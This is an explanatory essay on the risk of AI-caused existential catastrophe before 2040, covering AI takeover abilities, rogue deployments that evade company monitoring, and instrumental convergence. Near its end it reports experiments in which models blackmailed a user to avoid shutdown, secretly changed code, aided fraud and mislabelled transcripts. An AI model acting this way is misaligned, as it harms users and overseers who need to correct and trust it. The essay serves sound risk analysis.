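# Near-Term Existential Risk from AI in the 2020s and 2030s

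## What would count as an existential catastrophe from AI before 2040?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction, or leave people alive but permanently without control over their future. The concern predates current AI systems. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) ranked ways intelligent life on Earth might suddenly end, very roughly by likelihood, and put a badly programmed superintelligence just above an engineered virus. In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Brookings, *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?*, 2025). By September 2026 researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, were saying publicly that AI might cause human extinction within a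 decade.

The disagreement over such warnings is partly about what AI can do and partly just about words. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* points out in its account of the September warnings that some people who give odds of "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Two people can therefore give the same odds for different events.

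### Extinction, disempowerment and lesser disasters

An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control over its future. This is close to Bostrom's definition, which covers the annihilation of Earth-originating intelligent life and any permanent, drastic cut in its potential. Read literally, his wording leaves a gap for AI, because machines that outlived humanity would also be Earth-originating intelligent life. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses a plainer test for extinction, which is whether any living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) also counts an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as an existential catastrophe. That fits under loss of control, because survivors who could not rebuild civilisation would have little or no say over the future.

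Disempowerment is a state in which humans survive, and might even be numerous and rich, but can no longer decide what happens to them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises three forms that Bales distinguished in 2024: domination, in which AI systems actively exercise power over people; incapacitation, in which they undermine people's power to get what they want; and disenfranchisement, in which they become the main influence on humanity's future. Handing a decision to a machine is none of these as long as people can take the decision back. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore call a case existential only when the realistic means of restoring human influence are permanently lost.

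Losing control of one AI system is a much smaller event than an existential catastrophe. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines "loss of control" as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A single program on rented servers could meet that definition while human affairs carried on as before.

Forecasters often ask instead about a global catastrophe. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of AI experts, practised forecasters and the public in May and June 2026, defines this as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. At today's population, that would be over 800 million deaths, which is far worse than any recent disaster, but humanity could survive it.

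A disaster that kills a million people falls short of all these definitions. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, counted four pandemics in the past hundred years that each killed at least a million people, and none was an existential catastrophe.

- **Extinction.** The Hong Kong flu killed about a million people from 1968 on, and the world's population grew straight through it.
- **Disempowerment.** During Covid-19 governments closed and reopened schools, bought vaccines and answered to voters for the results. People went on deciding, well or badly.
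- **Global catastrophe.** HIV/AIDS has killed tens of millions, but over more than four decades. A million deaths would be about 0.0118% of the population that Samotsvety expected for 2029, so the 10% threshold lies some 850 times higher.
- **Existential catastrophe in general.** The Second World War killed tens of millions, and the countries it ruined rebuilt. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, observes that the world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust scarcely show on a graph of world population.

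Bostrom calls such disasters "endurable", which he notes does not mean acceptable. To distinguish them from existential disasters, he borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit argued that, contrary to what most people think, the difference between the two wars is greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because killing everyone also prevents all later generations from existing.

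Even if one rejects Parfit's valuation, a death toll cannot determine whether a catastrophe is existential, because humanity might recover from enormous losses or be permanently disempowered with few or no deaths. A disaster with a million victims could still be the first stage of something worse, but anyone who claims this needs to explain separately why the harm would spread, why nobody would stop it, and why the survivors would never recover.

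"Before 2040" means the thirteen years from December 2026 to the end of 2039. The mid-2040s are a sensible outer limit, since a process that starts in the late 2030s could take several years to finish. Permanence is also hard to date. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a society's failure to recover by a given year does not prove that it never will.

### How a language-model system works

Most of the concern about this period centres on systems built around a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to predict text. The network consists of layers of simple units, and its output depends on the strengths of the connections between them, called weights. In the first stage of training, the network repeatedly predicts what comes next in a vast body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right continuation a little more likely. Bengio and colleagues describe training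 on billions or trillions of examples, with tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Knowledge of grammar, facts and computer code improves prediction, so the network learns a good deal of each. The resulting base model can continue a text but has no particular tendency to be useful.

Developers then train the model further. They may show it worked examples of the behaviour they want. They also use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts and shifts its weights towards whatever scored well. Sometimes the score reflects human preferences. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often supply the score by checking the answer or running the code, which allows practice on a very large scale. What scores well is not always what the developers had in mind, and this is one source of misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developers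 did not intend.

Reinforcement learning also teaches models to reason at length before they answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until ground, and stays dry until drowned. A model without this training immediately answered "a sugar cube". A reasoning model wrote out the clues, considered and rejected a pencil and a candle, and settled on a coffee bean. Developers call this intermediate text a chain of thought. It uses more computing power for each answer, but has brought large gains on hard problems.

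On its own, the model only produces text. An agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by acting on computers or in the world. To turn the model into one, developers surround it with software that executes its commands, such as searching the web or running a program, and returns the results so the model can choose the next step. Notes saved to a file can serve as memory. Because a trained model is a file of numbers, a company can run many copies at once, with one dividing up a job and the others working on the parts. "LLM-centred system" refers to this whole assembly, including teams of copies. An argument that a text predictor could never do something dangerous has to apply to the whole system, but many such arguments apply only to the base model.

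The standard measure for AI agents is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, has agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which agents' success rate falls to 50%. An eight-hour horizon refers to the time people need for the task, not how long the agent runs. It also doesn't mean that the agent can replace an employee, because the tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with clear criteria for success.

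By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because the best models had begun to outgrow its tasks. In its November update, which added much longer tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. The models' judgement lags behind their other abilities. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models had designed for them were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

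AI is speeding up its own development. METR studied Anthropic's internal research for eleven weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though human researchers were still in charge of the process.

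### Three routes and two questions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI at least as able as skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Definitions of AGI vary, and forecasts of when it will arrive depend on the definition used. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey in April and May 2026, uses a demanding definition. It requires a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Superintelligence is an AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work.

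Such abilities could lead to an existential catastrophe by three main routes. In a takeover, one or more misaligned AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. In deliberate misuse, people use AI to cause the catastrophe, for instance by making biological weapons. In gradual loss of control, which *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes, institutions depend more and more on AI until humans no longer control them.

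The routes can overlap. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) lists a person deliberately unleashing a powerful system as one way of losing control. This begins as misuse and may end as takeover.

Whether any of this could happen before 2040 depends partly on the paradigm, or basic way of building AI, such as training a neural network to predict text. Other paradigms may follow the present one. Brookings reports that in a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. Some critics of these approaches want to bring back explicit symbolic reasoning, and others want systems that learn mainly from acting in an environment.

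The main question divides into two. The first is what LLM-centred systems could do if they keep improving through more computing power, better training and better tools. The second is what could come from an unexpected line of development that few people are watching and that might quickly overtake LLM-centred systems. There is plenty of evidence on the first question because anyone can test the current systems. An unexpected line by definition offers little to test, so the case has to rest on history and on theories of how intelligence works. The two questions are connected because LLM-centred systems may find the unexpected line themselves if they take over more of AI research.

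### Why "plausible" needs a number

Bengio and colleagues call three paths plausible: AI progress slows or plateaus by 2030, continues at its current rate, or accelerates dramatically. They are right that each is plausible, but at most one can happen, and the word doesn't indicate which is most likely. People use "plausible" for both a 0.1% risk and a 20% risk, which someone planning for the 2030s would treat very differently.

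The probability of an existential catastrophe from AI cannot be a frequency, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count. Bostrom takes it to be the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would have on the available evidence. In that sense, a risk can be real even if the catastrophe later turns out to have been impossible. For example, before the first atomic bomb test there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Real observers fall well short of this ideal. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate for AI is 10% to 20%, told CNN that people who give such figures are reporting a gut feeling. Even so, a gut feeling is easier to dispute when it is stated as the probability of a specific event by a specific date.

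The date matters because yearly risks accumulate. Samotsvety's four pandemics in a hundred years suggest a rate of 4% a year. The probability of at least one in ten years is then 1 − (1 − 0.04)¹⁰, or 33.5%, which is less than 40% because some decades would contain more than one. By the same formula, a constant 1% yearly risk of an AI catastrophe would come to about 12% by the end of 2039. A constant rate is a fair first guess for influenza, but it is a poor one for AI because the technology changes every few months. Ten years of almost no risk followed by three years at a little over 4% would also give about 12%, so the probability of a catastrophe by a given date doesn't show how the risk is spread over the period.

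Conditional probabilities cause more confusion. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. *If* that happens, the experts put a 25% chance on its happening by 2039. The overall chance by 2039 is therefore about 0.80 × 0.25, or 20%. (This is only approximate, as the product of two medians need not be the median of the products.)

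Given a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, suppose for illustration that its arrival would carry a 10% chance of existential catastrophe within the same period. AGI would then contribute 0.20 × 0.10, or 2%, to the total risk, and AI that falls short of AGI would add to that. Two forecasters who agree about everything could therefore give different figures, one reporting the 10% risk if AGI arrives and the other the 2% risk that accounts for the chance it doesn't.

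The event being forecast also needs a careful definition. The median expert in the May and June survey gave a 62% probability to a major AI-driven harm event by 2050, but the threshold was only 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. To convert a forecast of global catastrophe into one of existential catastrophe, Sienicki and Sienicki multiply the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe by the chance that it ends in an existential outcome, then add the probability of reaching such an outcome without a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Gradual disempowerment belongs in that added term, which forecasters who consider only mass death have set to zero.

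## Do today's language-model systems have the abilities a takeover would need?

To take over, AI systems would have to overcome people who would stop them if they could. In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (2024), Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, listed the characteristics that earlier writers thought a takeover would require and checked how far the LLMs of the time had them. AI has changed so much since then that his answers need redoing, but the list is still useful.

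### Baum's list and formula

Six of the items are abilities, which Baum adapted from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

- Intelligence amplification: the system can raise its own cognitive abilities, for example by getting more computing power, copying itself or rewriting its code.
- Strategizing: it can plan towards distant goals in a complex environment that contains intelligent opponents.
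- Social manipulation: it can get people and institutions to help it, knowingly or not, by persuasion, trade, deception, distraction or coercion.
- Hacking: it can find and exploit security flaws in computer systems despite human opposition.
- Technology research: it can lead the development of new technologies, such as weapons or surveillance, that give it power over people.
- Economic productivity: it can earn money to buy what it needs, or automate so much of the economy that people become unnecessary.

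The seventh item is dangerous goals, meaning aims that would lead a system to seize control and then use it in some catastrophic way. Baum combines the seven in a formula:

R = P_T(C₁, …, C₆) × P_K(C₇)

The risk, R, is the product of two probabilities. P_T is the probability that the AI could take over, which depends on the six abilities C₁ to C₆. P_K is the probability that it would cause a takeover catastrophe if it could, which depends on its goals, C₇. To use invented numbers, if P_T were 2% and P_K were 30%, R would be 0.6%. Even a system certain to seek control would pose little takeover risk if it had almost no chance of gaining it.

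The six abilities can substitute for one another, so P_T is not simply the product of six probabilities. A system that persuades an employee to reveal a password may not need to hack anything, and one with plenty of money can pay for research. Baum left the form of the function open for this reason. He also warned that a system might have all six abilities and still fail, or lack one and succeed. Strategizing comes closest to being necessary, since Baum found it difficult to imagine a takeover without it.

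In July 2024 Baum judged P_T to be low, perhaps very low, for the LLMs then available. They showed some sign of every ability but were very weak at planning. In one test he describes, researchers asked GPT-4 for a sentence that still makes sense with its words in reverse order, as "Alice likes Bob" does. It answered "We need both to survive", which reverses to "Survive to both need we". Baum also saw large gaps in intelligence amplification, hacking and technology research. He saw more promise in social manipulation and economic productivity, with reservations about invented facts and loss-making companies.

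Intelligence amplification has clearly advanced since then. The main sign is the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic, although Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. The other five abilities need more discussion.

### Planning

On METR's current scale, GPT-4 had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The horizon had doubled about eight times in three years.

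The 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview's time horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite take people 16 hours or longer. In January, METR (2026) had increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it passes in order to measure its horizon precisely. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and METR's interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours.

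The November update, which includes longer tasks, puts the best models even higher. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

Some of these doublings were harder to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The early progress since GPT-4, about three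 of the eight doublings, fell in this easier range, so the recent progress is more impressive.

So LLM-centred systems can now keep a long piece of work on course, which they could not do in 2024. METR's tasks don't show whether these systems can strategize in Baum's sense, because his definition includes intelligent opponents and the tasks have none. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists the lack of opponents among several ways in which METR's own researchers concede that their tasks are unrealistic. Computers also score every task, few tasks punish mistakes, and few require an agent to conserve a limited resource. METR (2026) adds that none of the tasks involves interaction with a human, so it isn't clear what a three-year horizon would mean for a project that people normally carry out with a manager and colleagues.

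There is some evidence that systems built with language models can plan against opponents. In 2022, researchers at Meta combined a language model with separate planning and learning algorithms and reached human-level play at Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal. Baum took this as a hint that LLMs might be most dangerous as components of larger systems. But Diplomacy has fixed rules, every player can see the board, and losing has no consequences outside the game. A system planning a takeover would have to guess what its opponents know and which of its own actions would alarm them, and it would get no feedback on those guesses until it was too late.

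The best current evidence on models' judgement is mixed. Models failed to design useful evaluations for METR's staff and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Newsroom America also reports that on the design task, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year ago were "clearly below" it. That bar is evidently lower than the standard METR's staff would need to actually use the evaluations. Judgement is improving from a low base, but METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this sort of work to remain hard to establish.

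### Persuasion

Baum listed social manipulation as a strength of the 2024 models, on fairly thin evidence. An LLM had reportedly persuaded a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots, by claiming to have a vision impairment. In a separate experiment, LLMs played a game in which one player secretly kills the others while they try to identify the killer, and the more advanced models did better.

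Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments AI-generated content can now influence people as effectively as content written by humans. This is limited evidence of an ability to take over, since people try to persuade one another all the time and nobody has taken over the world that way. The experiments are also weak evidence that an AI system could persuade an engineer to give it a password, because the engineer may lose a job by agreeing, while a volunteer who reads a message in a study usually loses nothing.

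Baum's definition includes trade, however, so a system could meet it without superhuman eloquence. With money, it could hire people who never learn whom they are working for. By early 2026 at least 700 million people were using the leading AI systems every week, so even a very low success rate in recruiting them could produce many helpers. Most of these helpers would be no use, because a takeover needs the cooperation, or at least the inattention, of particular people in particular jobs.

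The evidence on persuasion has therefore changed less than the evidence on planning. LLMs were already good at persuasion and are presumably better now, but except in a game, these tests did not pit a system against people who knew it was an AI and wanted to stop it.

### Hacking

In 2024 Baum found that LLMs were useful tools for human hackers but seemed unable to carry out an operation by themselves. The second finding is now out of date. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Mythos Preview could carry out a network attack from beginning to end. The institute expected this ability to endanger only weak, unprotected networks at first. The Decoder says that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already on general release, reportedly does slightly better on similar simulated attacks.

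Other results concern how many flaws models find. The security company Palo Alto Networks had early access to Mythos and two other advanced models, and said that three weeks of analysis with them matched a year of manual testing and covered more ground. In some cases the models combined several minor weaknesses into a critical one. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such threats, so its claims are weaker evidence than they would be from a disinterested source. Mozilla's figures are stronger evidence because they count flaws that were fixed. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in its Firefox browser and fixed 423 security issues in April 2026, which it called a record.

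Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender (2026), longstanding critics of AI companies' claims, argue in *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* that the AI hacking incidents of mid-2026 were fundamentally security failures, and that talk of "runaway" models shifts responsibility from the companies to their products. They may well be right about responsibility. But poor security in these cases is little reassurance about what AI systems are able to do, because a great many of the world's computers are also poorly secured and an attacker can choose which ones to attack.

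None of these tests included a determined defence, which is the better reason for caution. Mozilla wanted its flaws found. In a real conflict, defenders would use the same models to hunt for intruders, and they can repair software, cancel passwords and switch machines off. Breaking into a system is also easier than keeping control of it once the owner has noticed, and an AI system attempting a takeover would have to keep control for as long as its plan depended on the machines.

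### Technology research

Baum imagined a takeover by an AI that leads the invention of technologies people cannot counter. The LLMs of 2024 fell far short of this. Scientists used them as assistants, mostly in chemistry and biochemistry, where the structure of molecules is somewhat like that of language. The models that were best at research were specialised and would have been poor at everything else a takeover needs. Meta withdrew one of them, Galactica, three days after its public release because it invented false science.

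General-purpose models have since overtaken many of the specialised ones. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's account of Claude Fable 5.2, which the company released in November 2026. According to Anthropic, the model solved two open problems in theoretical physics. It also controlled physical robots on tasks for which it had no specific training, and on a test with a simulated two-armed robot it beat most of the AI systems built specifically to control robots. Anthropic describes the model's results in designing hardware devices only as promising. Together with this year's AI-made mathematics, these results remove Baum's objection that LLMs could only assist with research or had to be specialists to do it well.

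None of these results is a new technology. Solving a physics problem takes computing power and a way to check the answer, but to invent a weapon, a model would usually need a laboratory, materials and many rounds of trial and error. It would also have to hide the purpose of the work from the people who supplied these things. Baum allowed for human helpers who don't know what they are contributing to, but the research would then depend on social manipulation, and a large engineering project gives many people the chance to become suspicious.

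### Economic productivity

Baum's definition of economic productivity covers two very different achievements. One is a system earning enough to buy computing power or pay for favours. The other is AI automating the economy so thoroughly that it could run without people.

According to OpenAI figures reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the company's agents completed 46% of tasks of that length in its own research work without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs, 69% for communication tasks, and 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. OpenAI's researchers apparently find the agents worth the money, since median daily spending on coding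 agents was $2,400 in October, and the 90th percentile was $23,000.

An agent that can do work of this value could in principle earn money, though it would still need a customer and a way to get paid, so the lower of the two bars looks within reach. The higher bar is a long way off. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. That was desk work at an organisation that knows AI well. An AI that had got rid of people would also have to mine, build, repair and transport things, and keep the power stations running from the first day.

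### Does success on tests carry over to real work?

METR's horizon for the best models is now about a working week, yet OpenAI's agents fail at more than half of the tasks that take two to four hours. Critics have pointed to gaps of this kind. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates the length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. He gets about 9 minutes from Google's internal data and 16 minutes from OpenAI's. The horizons that benchmark scores would predict are 41 and 33 times as long.

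A gap would not surprise METR, though its size might. METR describes its task lengths as the time a capable newcomer would take, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project. Someone who knows the project would be much quicker, and Naam cites an estimate that this accounts for a factor of up to ten. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of a program checking it. Developers may add to the problem. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl note in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that companies sometimes tune models to do well on benchmarks in ways that don't transfer smoothly to real applications.

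The best models have outgrown the tests, so the tests understate how long a tidy task these models can complete. This is the usual reply to doubts about untidy tasks, but it gives no reason to think the models do better on them.

A stronger reply is that performance on real work is rising quickly too, which we can roughly check with the OpenAI figures. For each month, we can plot the two success rates, each at the middle of its range of task lengths, and draw the kind of curve that METR uses through them. The length at which the agents succeed half the time then rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling about every five months. The length at which they succeed 80% of the time hardly changes, going from about 13 minutes to about 16. A curve drawn through two points is very unreliable, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data, but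 the result agrees with Naam's finding that growth at 80% has been slow. The agents have become much better at sometimes doing long tasks but only slightly better at reliably doing short ones, which suggests why people on the two sides of this argument see progress so differently.

The success rate a takeover would need depends on the consequences of failure. If failed attempts have no consequences, as with looking for software flaws, a 50% success rate is excellent, because ten independent tries would succeed at least once 99.9% of the time. If a single failure would expose the plan, as with deceiving overseers, even an 80% success rate per step gives a ten-step plan only an 11% chance of success.

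Running many copies helps less than the first calculation implies, because copies of the same model tend to fail at the same things. METR found that on tasks near GPT-5's time horizon of a little over two hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts would not have helped with the tasks it always failed.

### How far are current systems from winning against resistance?

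METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the closest thing to a test against human opposition. METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, and to private information about how the companies monitored their agents. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust against the companies' efforts to find and stop it.

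This assessment drew on many kinds of evidence, but it did not include a test in which agents tried to outlast the security staff of the four companies. The arrangement also favoured the companies, which could redact private information or withdraw without a public announcement. The finding is also old by the standards of the field. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and much of the progress described in this section came after March.

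Even so, the distinction between starting something and sustaining it fits the rest of the evidence well. Since 2024, systems have become able, or nearly able, to carry out long, well-defined projects, break into weakly defended networks, produce original research, and do work that people will pay for, all when nobody interferes. Planning is no longer an obvious failure, as it was when GPT-4 couldn't reverse a sentence. Systems still fall short on judgement where no program can check the answer, reliability where one mistake is fatal, and persuasion of people who are on their guard, and they still depend on human labour. A takeover would require overcoming most of these limits at once, against opponents who adapt.

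P_T is therefore probably still low for the systems of December 2026, but Baum's "perhaps very low" is harder to defend than it was, and most of his reasons for it have weakened or no longer hold. He proposed treating growth in the six abilities as a warning sign that could justify stronger measures, up to halting development until the danger is resolved. That warning sign has now appeared in at least four of the six: intelligence amplification, planning, hacking and technology research. These are the four in which he had found LLMs furthest behind.

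## Would these systems try to take control?

An AI able to defeat humanity would still have to try, which is why Baum made dangerous goals his seventh condition. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, the philosopher Leonard Dung (2024) argues step by step that some AI would try, and concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. His use of "disempower" includes extinction, which he thinks is the most likely form.

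### Dung's five premises

1. By 2100, humanity will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering it.
2. If humanity is able to build such AI, someone will.
3. If someone does, at least some of this AI will be misaligned.
4. If some of it is misaligned, at least one misaligned system will try to disempower humanity.
5. If a capable system tries, it will succeed by 2100.

The conclusion follows if all five premises are true. A reader who is unsure can assign each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiply the probabilities. With invented numbers, 90% for each of the first four and 100% for the fifth would give 66%. Lowering only the first to 40% would reduce the result to 29%. Dung treats the product as a lower bound because the argument leaves out other routes to the same outcome, such as a person deliberately setting an AI against everyone else.

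The fifth premise is true almost by definition, since Dung calls an AI "capable" of something only if it would succeed whenever it tried. The argument therefore depends heavily on the first premise. Under this definition, an AI with a one-in-three chance of winning doesn't count as capable, although it would be a serious danger.

Dung supports the first premise by comparing AI with humans and other mammals. Humans control the planet because of their cognitive abilities, so something with better abilities in enough important areas could take control from them. He doesn't think this requires superintelligence. An AI that beat people at hacking, military strategy or persuasion might be enough, especially as a company with the computing power to train it could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies. Some researchers object that LLMs lack something essential to intelligence, such as a causal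 model of the world or the ability to learn from little data. Dung replies that critics need to say exactly which ability is missing and why further scaling won't produce it. LLMs' progress since GPT-4, the best model he discusses, has strengthened his reply. He says much less about how greater intelligence would lead to control. Humans build AIs, run their power supply and can read their messages, while chimpanzees never had such power over humans, so the comparison probably makes an AI's task look too easy.

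The second premise rests on incentives and the spread of knowledge. Powerful AI could bring money and military advantage. Computing gets cheaper and new algorithms are hard to keep secret, so more companies and states, and eventually small groups, will be able to build it. Treaties have restrained nuclear weapons, but Dung points out that nuclear weapons require large, visible projects, earn no profits, and frighten everybody. A better objection is that a weaker AI might try to take over, fail, and scare governments into stopping AI development. Dung answers that the incentives would remain, and that an AI clever enough to do great damage might also be clever enough to wait until it could win.

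The events of 2026 are a small test of this objection. After a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into real computer systems, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety (Cotra, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). OpenAI also slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Astra still came out within months. The incidents led only to voluntary delays, far short of a halt, though a disaster with many victims might have a larger effect.

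Dung supports the third premise by pointing to two difficulties. Developers have to specify what they want, and human wishes are so varied that any list will omit something important. Developers also have to make the AI pursue those goals in situations that never came up in training. At present they find and fix failures by trial and error. That stops working once a single failure could be final, and a misaligned AI that understood its position would have a reason to behave well until then.

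The natural objection is that powerful AI will develop from weaker AI by small steps. Developers could learn from harmless failures, and the first powerful AI they aligned could protect people from the others. Dung accepts that this is possible but thinks it requires too many things to go right: alignment must be fairly easy, the lessons must carry over to much more capable systems, the first developer must be careful, and its AI must be able to stop everyone else's. His reply is considerably stronger if there are many developers than if there are only a few. If each had an independent 10% chance of building a misaligned system, the chance that at least one would do so is 27% with three developers and 96% with thirty.

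### Why power would help with most goals

The fourth premise concerns motive. Suppose an error gives an AI the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It would have reason to disempower people even if it had nothing against them, because they might switch it off, ending its production, and because they control metal, energy and land that it could use. The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal. Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that some means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, are useful for a very wide range of ends.

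Because a means can be useful without being pursued, Dung adds that a powerful optimiser will pursue any means whose expected benefits outweigh its drawbacks. An AI capable of disempowering humanity would probably know that it was capable, would see the benefits, and would consider the drawbacks small. It would then try once it was confident enough of success.

People seem to be a counterexample, because more power would help most of them get what they want, yet very few try to conquer the world. Dung replies that no individual could succeed, that some would try if they could, and that others care about humanity and so are "aligned" with it. He takes more seriously the philosopher David Thorstad's point that human motives are a jumble of drives and dispositions, many of which hinder power-seeking, and that an AI's motives might be similar. Dung answers that messy motives would be unpredictable,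 which is no reason to expect them to be friendly. He adds that reinforcement learning trains a model to maximise a reward, which suggests that it will end up with a definite final goal and treat everything else as a means.

The second answer fits badly with his third premise, where he stresses that a model trained towards one goal sometimes pursues a different one in a new situation. The reward only shapes the model's weights and doesn't guarantee that the model's goal will be to maximise that reward. If training can't reliably instil the goal that developers intend, it may not reliably instil single-minded pursuit of any goal.

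The paperclip example also depends on a goal with no limit in amount or time. An AI that aims only to finish a piece of software by this evening might benefit from a stolen password, but it would gain almost nothing from ruling the world, and trying to would make it miss its deadline. The argument from instrumental convergence is therefore much stronger for systems with lasting, open-ended goals than for systems that do one job and stop. Companies have good commercial reasons to build the first kind, because an agent that can run a project for a month is worth more than one that needs new instructions every hour.

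### Moving the date to 2040

Dung says he chose 2100 as a compromise, since a later date would make his argument more plausible and an earlier one would make it more alarming. Moving the date to 2040 weakens the first premise most. He supports that premise partly by noting that the time left until 2100 is longer than the history of AI, which leaves room for another breakthrough if LLMs fall short. The thirteen years to the end of 2039 are less than a fifth of that history. He also relies on a projection that the computing power available for training the largest models will grow by about ten orders of magnitude between 2025 and 2100. At an even pace, it would grow by only two orders of magnitude by 2040.

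However, AI has advanced much faster since 2024 than his argument required. Mother Jones reports that researchers who used to think the most extreme danger was perhaps a decade away now place it within the next few years, though many of their assumptions remain hotly contested. If they are right, the first premise would hold by 2040.

The argument from the spread of knowledge no longer supports the second premise. Dung is probably right that if many small groups could build such AI, no government could stop them all. By 2040, however, the builders may still be a few companies and states with enormous data centres, which governments can find. Having fewer builders also makes the third premise less certain, by the arithmetic above, but the earlier date leaves less time to solve alignment, which makes the premise more likely. It is hard to say which effect is larger. The fifth premise is no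 longer nearly automatic, because an AI built in 2038 might not win until the 2040s.

The date affects the fourth premise only through the kind of AI that exists by then. The behaviour of today's systems is more relevant to 2040 than to 2100, because AI in 2040 is more likely to resemble them.

### Misbehaviour in experiments

Researchers have found plenty of misaligned behaviour by putting models in artificial situations. In 2025, some models blackmailed a user in a simulation to avoid being shut down. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues followed this in 2026 with four more case studies of leading models acting as agents. The models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later, and coached whistleblowers. There were no real victims. The researchers designed the scenarios to be high-stakes, so the results show what models can do under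 pressure, not how often they do it in ordinary work.

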